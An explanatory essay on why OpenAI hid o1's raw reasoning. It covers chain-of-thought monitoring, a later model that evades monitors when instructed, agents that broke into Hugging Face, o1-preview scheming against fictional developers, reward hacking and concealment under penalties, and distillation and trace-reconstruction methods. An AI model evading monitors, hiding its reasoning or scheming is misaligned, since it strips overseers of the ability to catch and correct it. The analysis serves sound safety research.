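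By the time the monitoring was live, the chain of thought had become less useful for detecting misbehavior. OpenAI reported in the same overview that Astra was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and less likely to write incriminating information in its chain of thought. In the system card, quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, OpenAI called the decrease "substantial" and said it appeared at most output lengths. OpenAI also found that Astra could sometimes evade its monitors when researchers instructed it to.

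The decline makes some of OpenAI's other results harder to interpret. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. OpenAI took this as a sign of better alignment, and it had other evidence, including tests in which Sol often took a tempting opportunity to cheat and Astra never did. But if the flags depended partly on the reasoning, a model that reveals less will receive fewer of them even if it behaves no better. The same doubt applies to the fall from o1-preview to o1 in 2024, when OpenAI had not published a measure of monitorability.

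OpenAI says that preserving monitorability is still a core goal of its research. It also concluded from the results that developers need ways to audit models beyond reading the chain of thought. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra uses looped transformers, a design that can run text through the same layers of the network repeatedly and so do more of its work without writing it down. Some outside experts feared that other companies would copy the design and take it further, until nobody could read a model's reasoning at all, though they did not necessarily think it had made Astra itself harder to monitor.

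### What outsiders can check

Almost everything known about this monitoring comes from OpenAI. Fortune (2026) reported in August, citing OpenAI, that the company had begun to scrutinize its agents' reasoning much more closely. OpenAI has published the share of responses its monitors flagged and, for the 2025 monitor, the error rates. Outsiders cannot repeat those measurements because they have neither the test sets nor the chains of thought.

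In its December 2025 evaluations, OpenAI was able to compare its own models with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Kimi K2 Thinking and a small DeepSeek model because those models' developers gave access to the full chain of thought. A researcher at one of those companies could not run the same comparison on o3 or GPT-5.

The Hugging Face incident is a partial exception. OpenAI let METR, a nonprofit that assesses the dangers of advanced AI, and Redwood Research examine the agents' transcripts, and their report quotes the reasoning directly. METR took no payment for the work but accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models for its experiments (METR, 2026). OpenAI chose the dates the investigation would cover, 26 June to 13 July. The agents' first known message-board post was on 12 May, during a training run, so the investigation did not cover the period when monitoring might have caught the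 posting earliest.

Customers can't check much either, even when the monitoring affects them. OpenAI warned that Astra's monitors would sometimes stop legitimate work, including work with no obvious connection to cybersecurity. In ChatGPT and in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, the user may then be asked to review the action before the model continues, while a task running through the API stops. OpenAI did not say that it would show customers in either case the reasoning that triggered the monitor.

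## The competitive reason: preventing rivals from training on the reasoning

If Willison interpreted "competitive advantage" correctly, OpenAI hid o1's raw reasoning partly to stop rivals from training on it. Experiments since the launch show that the company had good cause to worry, because a weaker model learns far more from a stronger model's reasoning than from its answers.

### How a rival would use the text

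Distilling a reasoning model, or training another model on its outputs, takes four steps:

1. The rival collects problems, preferably hard ones whose answers a program can check, such as competition mathematics and coding tasks.
2. It sends each problem to the stronger model, the teacher, and records the reasoning and the answer. Researchers call the recorded reasoning a trace.
3. It discards the traces that end in a wrong answer.
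4. It trains a weaker model, the student, to reproduce the remaining traces token by token.

In the potato problem from Parascandolo's talk, 29 bags and then 17 more, at 7 kilos each, come to 322 kilos. If the rival has only the answer, the student learns to write "322" after this question. It doesn't learn how to calculate the total, and "322" is useless for the next problem, which will have different quantities.

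A trace might read, "29 plus 17 is 46. But the question asks for kilos, not bags, so I need to multiply by 7. That gives 322." The student practises adding the two sales, noticing that 46 answers a different question, and converting bags to kilos, all of which it can reuse on other problems. Noticing the mistake may be the most valuable part, since GPT-3 wrongly answered 46.

The steps are also easier to learn than writing the answer directly. Suppose the student has a 5% chance of writing 322 immediately after the question, but a 90% chance of getting each of the three steps right after writing the previous ones. Its chance of getting the whole trace right is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73%. Training then only has to make small corrections to steps the student usually gets right already.

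### The experiments of January 2025

The best-known demonstration came from the Chinese company DeepSeek, four months after o1-preview's release. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a reasoning model, R1, and six smaller models that the company distilled from R1's outputs.

DeepSeek had an intermediate version of R1 attempt each problem several times and kept only the correct attempts. It also discarded reasoning that mixed languages or was hard to read. This produced about 600,000 samples, and DeepSeek added about 200,000 more on subjects such as writing and translation. It then trained the smaller models to imitate the whole set, without reinforcement learning.

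For comparison, DeepSeek trained a model with 32 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) by reinforcement learning alone for more than 10,000 steps. It solved 47.0% of the problems on the 2024 AIME. A distilled model of the same size solved 72.6% and also did better on the other three tests. OpenAI's o1-preview had solved 44.6% of the AIME problems, so imitation was enough for a fairly small model to do much better than o1-preview in mathematics.

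A large company could have bought this much reasoning cheaply. DeepSeek's 800,000 samples contain about 4.3 billion tokens, based on the average length it reported. If OpenAI had shown o1-preview's reasoning through the API, a rival could have bought that many output tokens for about $259,000 at the listed price, plus the cost of any attempts it discarded.

In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) needed far fewer traces. They gathered 59,029 questions and recorded the reasoning of Google's Gemini on each one. They then selected 1,000 difficult, varied and well-formatted examples and used them to train a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. The training took 26 minutes on 16 Nvidia H100 chips.

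After this training, Qwen's score on the 2024 AIME rose from 26.7% to 50.0%. It reached 56.7% when the researchers made the model reason for longer by adding the word "Wait" whenever it was about to stop. The exam has only 30 problems, so these scores correspond to 8, 15 and 17 correct answers. On a set of PhD-level science questions, the final model scored 59.6%, well below o1-preview's 73.3%.

The choice of examples mattered a lot. Training on 1,000 traces picked at random, or only for length or variety, gave AIME results about 30% worse on average than the selected set, and training on all 59,000 didn't substantially improve them. Correct answers seem to have mattered less. Only 53.6% of the selected traces ended in a correct answer, and Muennighoff and colleagues kept the others because they wanted the student model to learn the reasoning process.

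A thousand examples are unlikely to teach a model mathematics. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) interprets the result as evidence that the model already has the ability to reason after its initial training, and that the traces bring it out. If so, a rival would not need o1's reasoning in particular, because good traces from any capable model might be enough. DeepSeek's higher score suggests that more traces, or a better teacher model, can still help.

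Later models surpassed all of these scores long ago. The two studies also don't show how much of the benefit came from the reasoning itself, because neither tested a student model trained on the same teacher's answers without the reasoning. DeepSeek compared imitation with reinforcement learning, and the s1 team compared its model before and after training.

### Learning from answers and summaries

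Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2026), in *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces*, made the missing comparison. They used R1 as the teacher because its reasoning is public, and trained two small student models, Qwen and Llama, on R1's responses to 10,000 questions. The table shows some of the students' scores on JEEBench (physics, chemistry and mathematics problems) and MATH500 (competition mathematics problems).

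| What the student trained on | Qwen, JEEBench | Llama, JEEBench | Llama, MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | 28.3% | 16.6% | 42.1% |
| R1's answers | 21.6% | 17.2% | 44.0% |
| Summaries and answers | 24.0% | 18.2% | 45.8% |
| Reconstructed reasoning and answers | 36.3% | 24.2% | 50.2% |
| R1's actual reasoning and answers | 43.7% | 23.8% | 59.6% |

Training on R1's answers improved Llama only slightly and made Qwen worse, and adding summaries made little difference. Training on the actual reasoning produced large gains. These results support OpenAI's decision as a business measure, since a rival who simply trained on the answers and summaries ChatGPT displayed would have gained little.

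The reconstructed reasoning is a problem for that strategy. Zhang and colleagues used a small open model much weaker than R1 to train another model to take a question, an answer and a summary, and write a plausible chain of thought connecting them. Student models trained on these reconstructions did better than those trained on the answers and summaries, and on one test Llama did slightly better with the reconstructions than with R1's real reasoning. The researchers suggest that dead ends in real reasoning can interfere with learning, while a model given the answer writes a cleaner path to it.

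They also tried the method on OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini, which hides its reasoning. When Qwen trained on that model's summaries and answers, its JEEBench score fell to 1.6%. The example summary in the paper suggests a possible cause, since it describes a plan to set up a proportion and solve the resulting equations but contains none of the calculations. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* describes an even less useful Claude summary, which covered only how to format the answer.

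Qwen scored 31.6% after training on the reconstructed reasoning, compared with 19.7% after training directly on the small open model's own traces, so GPT-5.4 mini's answers and summaries must have helped. Collecting them for 10,000 questions cost $173.28.

When the researchers used R1 instead of the small open model to train the reconstructing model, Qwen's score rose to 43.7%. But Qwen reached the same score when it trained directly on R1's traces, with no input from GPT-5.4 mini, and Llama scored higher with R1's traces than with the reconstructed ones. A rival gains little by reconstructing a model's hidden reasoning when an equally good model shows its reasoning. Zhang and colleagues expect the method to be most useful when the target model is much stronger than any model whose reasoning the rival can already read.

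Other researchers have reached similar conclusions about summaries. In a test with an open model, *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that a student model learned as much from reasoning expanded from summaries as from the full traces. *RECAST* (2026) proposes a way to reconstruct reasoning from final answers alone. If this works, withholding the summaries would not be enough either.

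A reconstruction does not have to match the original reasoning to be useful for training. Zhang and colleagues could not tell whether their text resembled what GPT-5.4 mini had actually written, but they argue that this doesn't matter to someone who only wants to train a better student model. A developer debugging a prompt, however, needs the model's real reasoning and would be misled by a plausible invention. Once reconstruction works, hiding the reasoning can therefore hurt honest customers more than rivals.

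Hiding the reasoning probably protected OpenAI better in September 2024 than it does now. These reconstruction methods learn from models whose reasoning is visible, and DeepSeek describes o1 as the first reasoning model, so a rival at the time would have struggled to find anything comparable to learn from.

### Altering the reasoning so that it teaches less

Some researchers have looked for a way to show customers a model's reasoning while making it poor training material. *Antidistillation Sampling* (2025) introduced a method that much of the later work builds on. It adjusts the token probabilities of the model producing the reasoning (the teacher) to favour tokens that still seem plausible for that model but are less useful to a model trained on its output (the student). A stand-in student is used to estimate which tokens those are.

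Text altered in this way can be bad for human readers as well as for student models. According to *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026), the method often produces broken grammar, nonsense words and repetitive loops, while a competing method produces abrupt changes of topic. The paper proposes a less noticeable alteration, based on research showing that a few sentences in a trace disproportionately influence the answer.

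*Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) describes a related problem with how researchers judge these defences. A model can keep giving correct answers while its visible reasoning turns into meaningless fragments in several languages. The defence would pass a test that checks only the answers, even though a customer could not follow the reasoning.

Rewriting the finished trace may work better. *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation* (2025) examined the passages in which a model talks to itself. They contain little reasoning, but they are hard for a student model to predict, so they have an outsized effect on its training. The paper proposes rewriting traces to disrupt distillation, and its tests, including human judgments, indicate that the rewritten versions keep the original information. In *Protecting Language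 Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026), student models trained on rewritten traces scored about 10% on a general knowledge test, close to random guessing.

Even a successful rewrite would protect OpenAI only partly. Zhang and colleagues point out that a rival can ignore the altered reasoning and reconstruct its own from the answers. Customers would also have to trust that the rewrite had not changed anything important, just as they have to trust the summarizer. Still, a reliable rewrite would tell them more than a short summary. OpenAI could not have used any of these methods when it launched o1, because the earliest appeared in April 2025.

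### Whether the safety language was a smokescreen

Shortly after the launch, Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher at Redwood Research, suggested that OpenAI's safety explanation might be mostly a smokescreen, and that the company may simply have wanted to stop competitors from fine-tuning their models on the chain of thought. OpenAI staff later cited "competitive distillation" as a reason not to show all of the reasoning.

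Willison made a weaker claim than Shlegeris. He listed both the commercial reason and the safety reason without calling either a pretext.

OpenAI's choice of what to hide is good evidence for Shlegeris's reading. It hid even the harmless working for mathematics and programming problems, which the safety reason did not justify hiding and which a rival would most want. Mathematics and code make up about three quarters of the samples that DeepSeek used to train its smaller models.

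However, a purely commercial motive would not explain everything OpenAI did. It trained the full o1 with a judge that could not see the reasoning, tested a deception monitor before the launch, and published experiments on how penalties teach a model to conceal its plans. A company interested only in blocking rivals could have hidden the reasoning and trained it however it liked. "Smokescreen" is also a strong word, since OpenAI's explanation openly lists competitive advantage among its reasons.

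DeepSeek's safety tests provide some evidence that raw reasoning can contain material missing from the answers. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that, without its external safety filter, R1's safety score on HarmBench, a test built around harmful requests, was 58.0% with the reasoning hidden and 35.0% with it shown. DeepSeek had tried to prevent this by penalizing harmful content in the reasoning as well as in the answer during safety training.

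That gap is unusually large. Averaged over six tests, the scores were 89.7% with the reasoning hidden and 85.9% with it shown, and on two of the tests R1 did slightly better with the reasoning shown. DeepSeek says R1's weakness on HarmBench came largely from questions about intellectual property, such as requests for song lyrics. Switching on the external filter raised the HarmBench score with the reasoning shown to 89.3%. The results support OpenAI's claim that raw reasoning may contain unsuitable text, but they suggest that a filter could catch much of it.

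Some people thought at the time of the launch that OpenAI wanted both to avoid embarrassing output and to protect expensive reasoning from imitators. This is more plausible than either motive alone. The safety concern explains why OpenAI tried to keep graders away from the reasoning, but the competitive concern better explains why it hid ordinary reasoning from paying customers. Shlegeris was probably right that competition mattered more in the decision to hide the reasoning.

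### Whether hiding the reasoning worked

OpenAI hid o1's raw reasoning but did not keep its lead for long. Within months, DeepSeek reported that R1 solved 79.8% of the 2024 AIME problems, compared with 79.2% for o1. OpenAI's launch post had given 74.4% for the full o1, so DeepSeek was probably quoting a later version's score. By either figure, R1 had matched o1 on this exam.

According to *DeepSeek-R1*, the company achieved this mainly through its own reinforcement learning. It started with DeepSeek-V3-Base and rewarded the model for correct final answers and for putting its reasoning in the required format, without first showing it examples of good reasoning. The resulting model, R1-Zero, improved from 15.6% to 77.9% on the AIME, but its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. To make R1, DeepSeek selected correct, readable reasoning from R1-Zero, had people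 and another DeepSeek model rewrite it in a more natural style, and began further training with the result.

OpenAI alleged in 2025, and again in 2026, that DeepSeek had distilled its models. This could mean that DeepSeek trained on answers from ordinary chat models such as GPT-4o, on o1's answers and summaries, or on o1's raw reasoning. Hiding the reasoning was meant to prevent only the last of these, and the allegation does not establish that DeepSeek obtained that text.

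In an expanded version of its paper, DeepSeek acknowledges that some of the web pages used to train DeepSeek-V3-Base contained "a significant number of OpenAI-model-generated answers", from which the model may have indirectly acquired knowledge. DeepSeek says it collected the pages through ordinary web crawling and did not intentionally include synthetic data from OpenAI in the final phase of that initial training. This denial covers only that phase, so it does not rule out later use of OpenAI's outputs.

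DeepSeek also used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2-Math-7B, which could not have learned from o1 because it came out in August 2024, a month before o1. The trained model solved 22.3% of the 2024 AIME problems, compared with 7.9% for a conventionally trained version of the same model and 9.3% for GPT-4o. This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can produce better reasoning without any text from o1. It doesn't show that R1 gained nothing from OpenAI, because 22.3% is far below R1's score and DeepSeek-V3-Base's training data included the web pages that Qwen2-Math-7B's did not.

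Outsiders could investigate further if they had DeepSeek's training data. The paper says that DeepSeek has publicly released its fine-tuning and reinforcement-learning data, but gives "xxx" where the address should be. It adds that the company supplied the data as an attachment during review. OpenAI would have records of who sent requests to its models and how many.

Companies other than DeepSeek have also faced such accusations. Zhang and colleagues note that in February 2026 Anthropic accused several competing laboratories of running large distillation campaigns against its models. Researchers have also shown that hiding a model's reasoning can fail outright. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* reports recovering hidden reasoning from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and from Claude.

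Hiding o1's reasoning may still have delayed some competitors, but nobody can know by how much without seeing what they would have done with the text. Developers who wanted reasoning traces soon got them from other models. The s1 team used Gemini, and by early 2025 others had released models trained on reasoning from R1 and from QwQ, an open reasoning model from the makers of Qwen. One of these, Bespoke-32B, was trained on 17,000 examples, none of them from o1, and solved 63.3% of the 2024 AIME problems, a higher score than o1-preview's.

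## Safety researchers' objections to the concealment

By hiding o1's reasoning from competitors, OpenAI also hid it from people who wanted to read it for safety reasons. Several of them objected online in the months after the launch. Most agreed with OpenAI that a readable chain of thought was valuable, but complained that OpenAI was wasting it. They wrote quickly, often under pseudonyms, and knew little about how OpenAI had trained the model.

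### Reasoning that nobody reads

The angriest response came from nostalgebraist, the blogger who thought people had exaggerated how unfaithful chains of thought were. In a comment under that post, nostalgebraist called the decision to hide o1's reasoning a turning point and "a step down a very bad road that we didn't have to choose."

The anger makes sense given how much nostalgebraist thought a reader could learn from the chain of thought. *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* asks the reader to imagine a tool that replaces one component of a language model with no loss of accuracy and prints, in plain English, what that component is doing. Researchers who study the inside of neural networks would treat it as a breakthrough, because their existing methods produce lists of features that are often hard to interpret. A chain of thought already does something similar for a reasoning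 model's extra computation. The words seem to matter to that computation, since a model that writes a long row of dots instead of reasoning doesn't normally get the same benefit.

nostalgebraist later admitted that the post had misdescribed one of the 2023 experiments on unfaithful reasoning, but thought its main conclusions still stood.

The chain of thought is useful as a safety tool only if someone reads it. nostalgebraist argued that if users couldn't read o1's chains of thought, nobody would read the great majority of them, and doubted that OpenAI would employ teams of people to read them at scale.

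Users could have helped check the reasoning even if most of them ignored it, as they probably would have. One commenter wondered in 2025 whether only 1% of users knew how to use it for debugging. If users read the reasoning in 1% of ten million conversations, they would cover 100,000, about as many as OpenAI checked in its first monitoring trial. They would also know what they had asked for, so they could notice an odd step that nobody had told a monitor to look for.

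nostalgebraist was too pessimistic about whether OpenAI could read chains of thought at scale, because a language model can do the reading instead of teams of people. OpenAI had shown this by March 2025 with its monitor for cheating in training. But nostalgebraist had good reason to doubt that OpenAI would do it. The company was slow to use such monitors on customers' conversations, and had not extended them to the agents that broke into Hugging Face.

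nostalgebraist also compared o1 to experiments by Anthropic researchers in which a model planned its deception in a "hidden scratchpad." The researchers had presented the scratchpad as a stand-in for future models that might do such reasoning invisibly. nostalgebraist had assumed that nobody would hide the text in real life, and joked that OpenAI had now built the hidden scratchpad from the science-fiction classic *Don't Build The Hidden Scratchpad*.

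The comparison is a little unfair, because OpenAI hid o1's scratchpad from users but could read it itself. nostalgebraist relied on the same distinction elsewhere, when discussing tests in which o1-preview deceived fictional developers. The tests depended on the assumption that these developers could not read the model's chain of thought, although o1's real developers could. Users, like the fictional developers, could not read it, and saw only the answer and a summary.

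nostalgebraist did not think the decision was inexplicable. OpenAI might have feared imitation, or it might have worried about faithfulness but been "organizationally incapable" of showing users anything it had not first made to look nice. Even a single round of training based on what OpenAI thought users liked could do the damage, without any feedback from actual users. But nostalgebraist still thought the price was too high.

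### The figure missing from the system card

On launch day, a commentator posting as eggsyntax asked what supported each part of OpenAI's explanation. The commentator doubted that the reasoning was faithful, given the research on earlier models, and asked why users should not see an unaligned chain of thought.

eggsyntax could imagine o1 writing out bomb-making instructions in its reasoning before deciding not to share them, but wasn't convinced that this happened. A model might find it easier to learn one set of rules for everything it writes than separate rules for its reasoning and its answers. OpenAI could have settled the matter with a single number. As eggsyntax complained, the system card gave the rate of disallowed content in the summaries but not in the raw reasoning.

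The missing number would have been informative whether it was high or low. If the raw text rarely contained disallowed material, OpenAI had little reason to hide it on those grounds. eggsyntax thought that if it contained such material much more often than the answers did, this would suggest that models reason more accurately when they can think without censorship. Another commenter found that plausible for political questions, where a model might need to consider insensitive ideas before writing a diplomatic answer.

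eggsyntax suggested a cheaper alternative to summarizing everything, which was to run a filter over each chain of thought and withhold or summarize only those that broke the rules. Someone objected that the gaps would be conspicuous. Users would notice which subjects made the reasoning disappear, and some would call it censorship. That is a real cost, but it seems smaller than the cost of hiding everything. The commenter who had raised the political example agreed that a filter could leave the reasoning on mathematics visible, and became more inclined to think that OpenAI had other motives.

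Outsiders could not check the rate of disallowed content. They also did not know how OpenAI had trained the reasoning, which mattered more to the company's promise of an unaltered chain of thought. Wei Dai, a computer scientist who has long written about AI alignment, pointed out the apparent contradiction in the launch post and asked what reward signal OpenAI had used. eggsyntax had heard rumours that OpenAI graded individual steps of the reasoning, but had seen no confirmation. Another reader guessed from the one published safety sample that every conversation with o1 began with a description of OpenAI's policies, but OpenAI's later account of deliberative alignment contradicts this.

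People who thought they were reading o1's reasoning could be mistaken. Soon after the launch, a user who played chess against o1-preview reported that its "hidden thoughts" were in bad German, with typos, nonsense and some English and French mixed in. The user thought this was a bug, possibly connected with their payment details. But the summarizer might have produced the bad German, as it might have produced the Chinese in later reports, in which case the German was not evidence about o1's reasoning.

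Publishing the raw chain of thought would have answered some of these questions, but it would not have shown whether OpenAI had kept training pressure off the reasoning. When OpenAI accidentally let graders read the reasoning of GPT-5.4 Thinking, it found no clear effect on the text in its own tests, so a member of the public would be very unlikely to notice the mistake from samples. Outsiders need to see the training records, or at least a detailed account of them, which a company can show to reviewers without publishing anything. Redwood Research reviewed OpenAI's account of that mistake and invited other AI companies to ask for reviews of similar documents. Outside review of this kind is probably the best answer to eggsyntax's objection, though it depends on whether the company asks for it and how much it lets the reviewer see.

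### Bad reasoning without bad publicity

Someone who replied to eggsyntax worried that OpenAI might not act if it found something alarming in the hidden reasoning. They assumed that OpenAI had graded the reasoning step by step, mostly on science and mathematics problems, where it is fairly easy to judge whether a step is correct. On other subjects the grader would be less reliable, and the model might reason in strange ways. OpenAI could then dismiss very bad reasoning as an expected side effect of training. It would have less reason to act because the public would never see the reasoning and the company's reputation would not suffer.

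eggsyntax agreed, and added that a company whose benchmark scores are rising has little incentive to care about "whatever random stuff the model says" on the way to an answer.

The argument about incentives doesn't depend on the assumption about how OpenAI trained o1, which may be wrong. If o1 had often written contemptuous remarks about its users in a public chain of thought before answering them politely, screenshots would have circulated within hours and OpenAI would have had to explain itself. Because the chain of thought was hidden, an employee who found such remarks would have had to persuade colleagues to spend time on a problem that no customer had complained about.

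Relying on embarrassment is a problem because OpenAI could end it by penalizing the contemptuous remarks until they stopped appearing, which is usually easier than finding out why the model produced them. One commenter predicted in 2025 that companies would notice that punishing bad thoughts during training reduced bad behaviour in their products, and that economic pressure and bad publicity would push them to do it. OpenAI's experiments on coding tasks had already shown the risk of this approach.

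Companies can also expose themselves to criticism by publishing what they find in the hidden reasoning, even if they withhold the raw text. OpenAI reported that o1-preview had invented references and, two years later, that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was less monitorable than its predecessor's. The second report produced an unflattering headline. These disclosures weaken the claim that hidden reasoning poses no reputational risk. However, OpenAI decided what to measure and when to report it, and an embarrassing behaviour that it had not thought to measure would not have harmed its reputation.

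### Demski's objection to the training

AI safety researcher Abram Demski argued in *o1 is a bad idea* (November 2024) that OpenAI's use of reinforcement learning was weakening the connection between what a model writes and how it reaches its answer. If he was right, publishing all of o1's reasoning would not have solved the problem.

Demski first argued that when a user asks GPT-4 to reason step by step, it processes its own reasoning much as it processes text written by a person, because nobody has trained it to do anything more sophisticated. If the reasoning improves the answer, it probably does so through its ordinary meaning. Demski stressed that this gives only weak insight into the model, since a great deal also happens inside the network.

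OpenAI trained o1 by rewarding whatever text led to better answers. The most obvious way to earn the reward is to reason better, but Demski thought the model could also learn subtle ways of prompting itself. Suppose, in the potato problem, that writing "overall" before the multiplication made the right answer more likely, for reasons unrelated to the word's meaning. Training would reinforce the habit, and a reader would see only a slightly wordy sentence. With enough such habits, the model would in effect have its own language. Demski quoted Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, who had said that reinforcement learning is working properly when "the models cease to speak English in their chain of thought."

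One reader saw a possible benefit if the text became obvious nonsense, because nobody would mistake it for an explanation. Fluent English that no longer means what it appears to mean is more dangerous, because people will trust it.

Demski also worried about the models' goals. Earlier language models learned mainly by imitating human text and absorbed many human assumptions from it. If someone asks GPT-4 for a plan to manufacture paperclips, it does not propose turning the solar system into paperclips. Reinforcement learning moves a model away from imitation and towards whatever the reward measures, so mistakes in the reward matter more. Readable reasoning would help people notice such mistakes, but Demski feared that reinforcement learning would also make the reasoning less readable.

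The first commenter replied that models trained to reason out loud might be better for safety than the alternatives, provided their reasoning stayed faithful. Demski agreed. He did not know how to guarantee faithfulness, but thought it was perhaps the most promising subject for safety research at the leading companies. When he later wrote that one could see o1 "actively scheming to deceive," someone asked whether being able to see it was a reason for optimism.

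Others doubted that the language would drift very far, because a reasoning model relies heavily on what it learned from human text when it abandons one approach and tries another. A large change would require a lot of training data, and ambitious real-world tasks supply less of it than mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. A language invented for mathematics might also remain intelligible, because its statements would have to pass those checks. Another commenter was not reassured, citing Shinichi Mochizuki's claimed proof of the abc conjecture, which is written in something like mathematical English but which very few people can follow.

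Evidence since then has been mixed. OpenAI's published samples from o1 were in ordinary English, but o3's reasoning was much stranger. OpenAI's March 2025 work on reward hacking included reasoning that dropped many small words but was still understandable: "So we need implement analyze polynomial completely? Many details. Hard." One reader took it as a first step towards hidden codes, but later called part of that comment overstated. In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025), METR argued that reasoning can leave things out and still contain enough for developers to monitor a model in practice, and said its experiments suggested that this might be the case. Demski's warning has not fully come true, but these results don't rule it out.

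### Kokotajlo's ranking

Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI earlier in 2024, replied in the comments that o1 could be an improvement or a setback depending on what one compared it with. He ranked four kinds of system:

1. Models trained mainly on human text, with a little training on human feedback, which developers combine into larger systems using ordinary software and prompts.
2. Models trained to write long chains of thought, with extra techniques to keep the reasoning faithful.
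3. Models trained to write long chains of thought without those techniques, so that the text develops into a highly optimized private language.
4. Models that don't have to put their reasoning into words at all, because they can pass information from one step to the next as numbers inside the network. Researchers call this "neuralese."

Kokotajlo thought that safety declined and capability increased from the first stage to the fourth. He predicted that companies would "gleefully progress down this chain" while explaining to themselves why each step was fine. He hoped that enough research on faithfulness could hold them at the second stage for some time, possibly until they built human-level AI.

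He had in mind techniques such as a paraphraser and an arrangement he called "shoggoth-face." A paraphraser is a second model that rewrites each piece of reasoning in different words before the first model continues. If "overall" worked as a private signal, the rewriting would often remove it, and the first model could rely only on the meaning. In shoggoth-face, one model does the reasoning and another writes the answer, so developers can train the second to write politely without teaching the first to hide its reasoning.

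Rewarding the model for understandable reasoning would not be enough. A participant later in the discussion explained that a grader can miss subtle patterns, so the model might learn to write text that only looks readable. The paraphraser has to vary the wording enough to destroy these patterns and resist manipulation by the text it rewrites. Both requirements become harder to meet as the reasoning model becomes more capable.

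Kokotajlo thought faithful reasoning would let developers notice when a model had the wrong goals, so they could change the training and try again. It would not itself give the model the right goals. He expected many of the lessons to apply to later kinds of system, but feared that companies would stop experimenting with the second kind once they had something more powerful. One participant doubted that much would carry over, because current safety methods depend so heavily on models using human language.

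OpenAI has not said that it used a paraphraser, or separate models for reasoning and answering, in o1. Its method seems to put o1 in the third category, although its published reasoning was still as readable as one would hope from a model in the second. The prediction looks partly right, since the looped design reported for GPT-6 Astra is a move towards the fourth category.

### Those who approved

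Some people interested in safety liked the announcement. One commenter's favourite detail was that OpenAI was not training the hidden reasoning to obey its content policy, because this gave the model no incentive to conceal deceptive thoughts. The commenter thought a model beyond human level would probably work out that someone was reading its reasoning, but that the text would likely provide a warning before models reached that level.

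Another argued that reasoning optimized to produce correct answers was much more likely to be faithful than reasoning optimized to look good. A model that spends thousands of tokens searching for the key idea in a problem gains little from reasoning written for show. eggsyntax agreed, but doubted whether a scratchpad could stay secret, because models train on internet text that includes accounts of experiments in which researchers inspected supposedly private scratchpads.

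The approving comments look sound about the training policy but are less convincing about OpenAI's example of manipulation. A commenter who found it plausible that o1's reasoning was faithful pointed to experiments with models trained on user feedback. Some of those models manipulated people while writing, even in their hidden scratchpads, as if they were acting in the users' best interests. A monitor looking for an admission of manipulation would find none, even though the models had no penalty to avoid.

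Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes widely read reviews of AI news, thought it made sense for OpenAI to hide the chain of thought by default and offer a summary, but he "would have greatly preferred" an option to see all of it. He also noted that people could see less of what o1 was doing than with earlier models, and expected that programmers would often paste its code without checking it carefully.

Mowshowitz supported some of OpenAI's secrecy. He praised the company for not publishing its research methods, because he worried that others might cheaply add the same reasoning ability to models that anyone can download and modify. He was also not much troubled by OpenAI enforcing its rules. He reported that OpenAI had cut off o1 access for Pliny, a well-known jailbreaker who had got past the new models' safeguards within hours, and wrote that it did so "simply because Pliny was violating the terms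 of service."

Mowshowitz's review also discussed a criticism of the policy that some commenters had praised. The critic argued that if OpenAI trains a model to give a particular answer regardless of its reasoning, it is teaching the model to think one thing and say another. Mowshowitz accepted that this could encourage deception, but he attributed about 90% of the problem to training methods that all the leading companies used and only about 10% to differences between OpenAI and Anthropic.

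The critic and the approving commenters were describing the same gap between the model's reasoning and its answer. Training the reasoning as well might close that gap, but it risks producing the concealment seen in OpenAI's later experiments. It therefore seems safer to leave the reasoning untrained so that a monitor can detect the gap.

### How strong the reaction was

nostalgebraist had seen some people express frustration but nothing like the intensity the decision seemed to deserve. This lack of heated debate, even more than the decision itself, was a main reason for writing the post on unfaithfulness. nostalgebraist guessed that safety researchers had already written off chains of thought as deceptive and so didn't mind losing them.

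The surviving comments fit the impression of a muted response, though they are a small and self-selected sample. Mowshowitz gave the decision three sentences in a very long review. He reserved his alarm for the tests in which o1-preview schemed against fictional developers, which he called a "five-alarm fire." Much of the discussion under his review was about whether those tests deserved that description. Demski published two months after the launch and admitted he was late for the news cycle. The sharpest public complaint about transparency on the first day came from Willison, who wrote as a software developer.

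nostalgebraist's guess explains part of this. eggsyntax, for one, began from the assumption that earlier models' reasoning had not been faithful. But the approving comments suggest another explanation, which is that some safety-minded readers saw a company promising not to train the reasoning and considered that more important than who could read it. Others thought the commercial motive obvious and expected nothing else.

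Interest grew later, but it led mostly to research rather than protest. One researcher wrote that faithful chain of thought had come to seem badly neglected since o1, and that if superhuman reasoning stayed faithful and legible, "we can all go home." In March 2025, OpenAI published its experiments on penalizing the reasoning, and a commenter who had wanted such a paper since 2023 welcomed it. The commenter hoped companies would adopt a standard of both keeping the reasoning free of training pressure and showing it to users, with a few legitimate exceptions, but thought it unrealistic to change what customers in general demanded and recommended talking to friends inside the companies.

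### What each remedy would fix

OpenAI could have responded to its critics by showing users the reasoning, giving outside researchers access to it, or changing how it trained the model, but none of these would have substituted for the others.

| Objection | Show users the text | Give researchers access | Change the training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody reads most of the reasoning | Mostly answers it | Helps, but covers only samples | No effect |
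| Outsiders cannot check OpenAI's claims | Reveals the content, not how OpenAI trained it | Answers it if they also see training records | No effect |
| Bad reasoning carries no reputational cost | Answers it, but may tempt OpenAI to train the text | Answers it only if they can publish | No effect |
| Reinforcement learning loosens the link between words and reasoning | No effect on the cause | Helps to measure the problem | Needed |
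| Training only the answers teaches deception | No effect on the cause | Helps to measure the problem | Needed, but may teach concealment |

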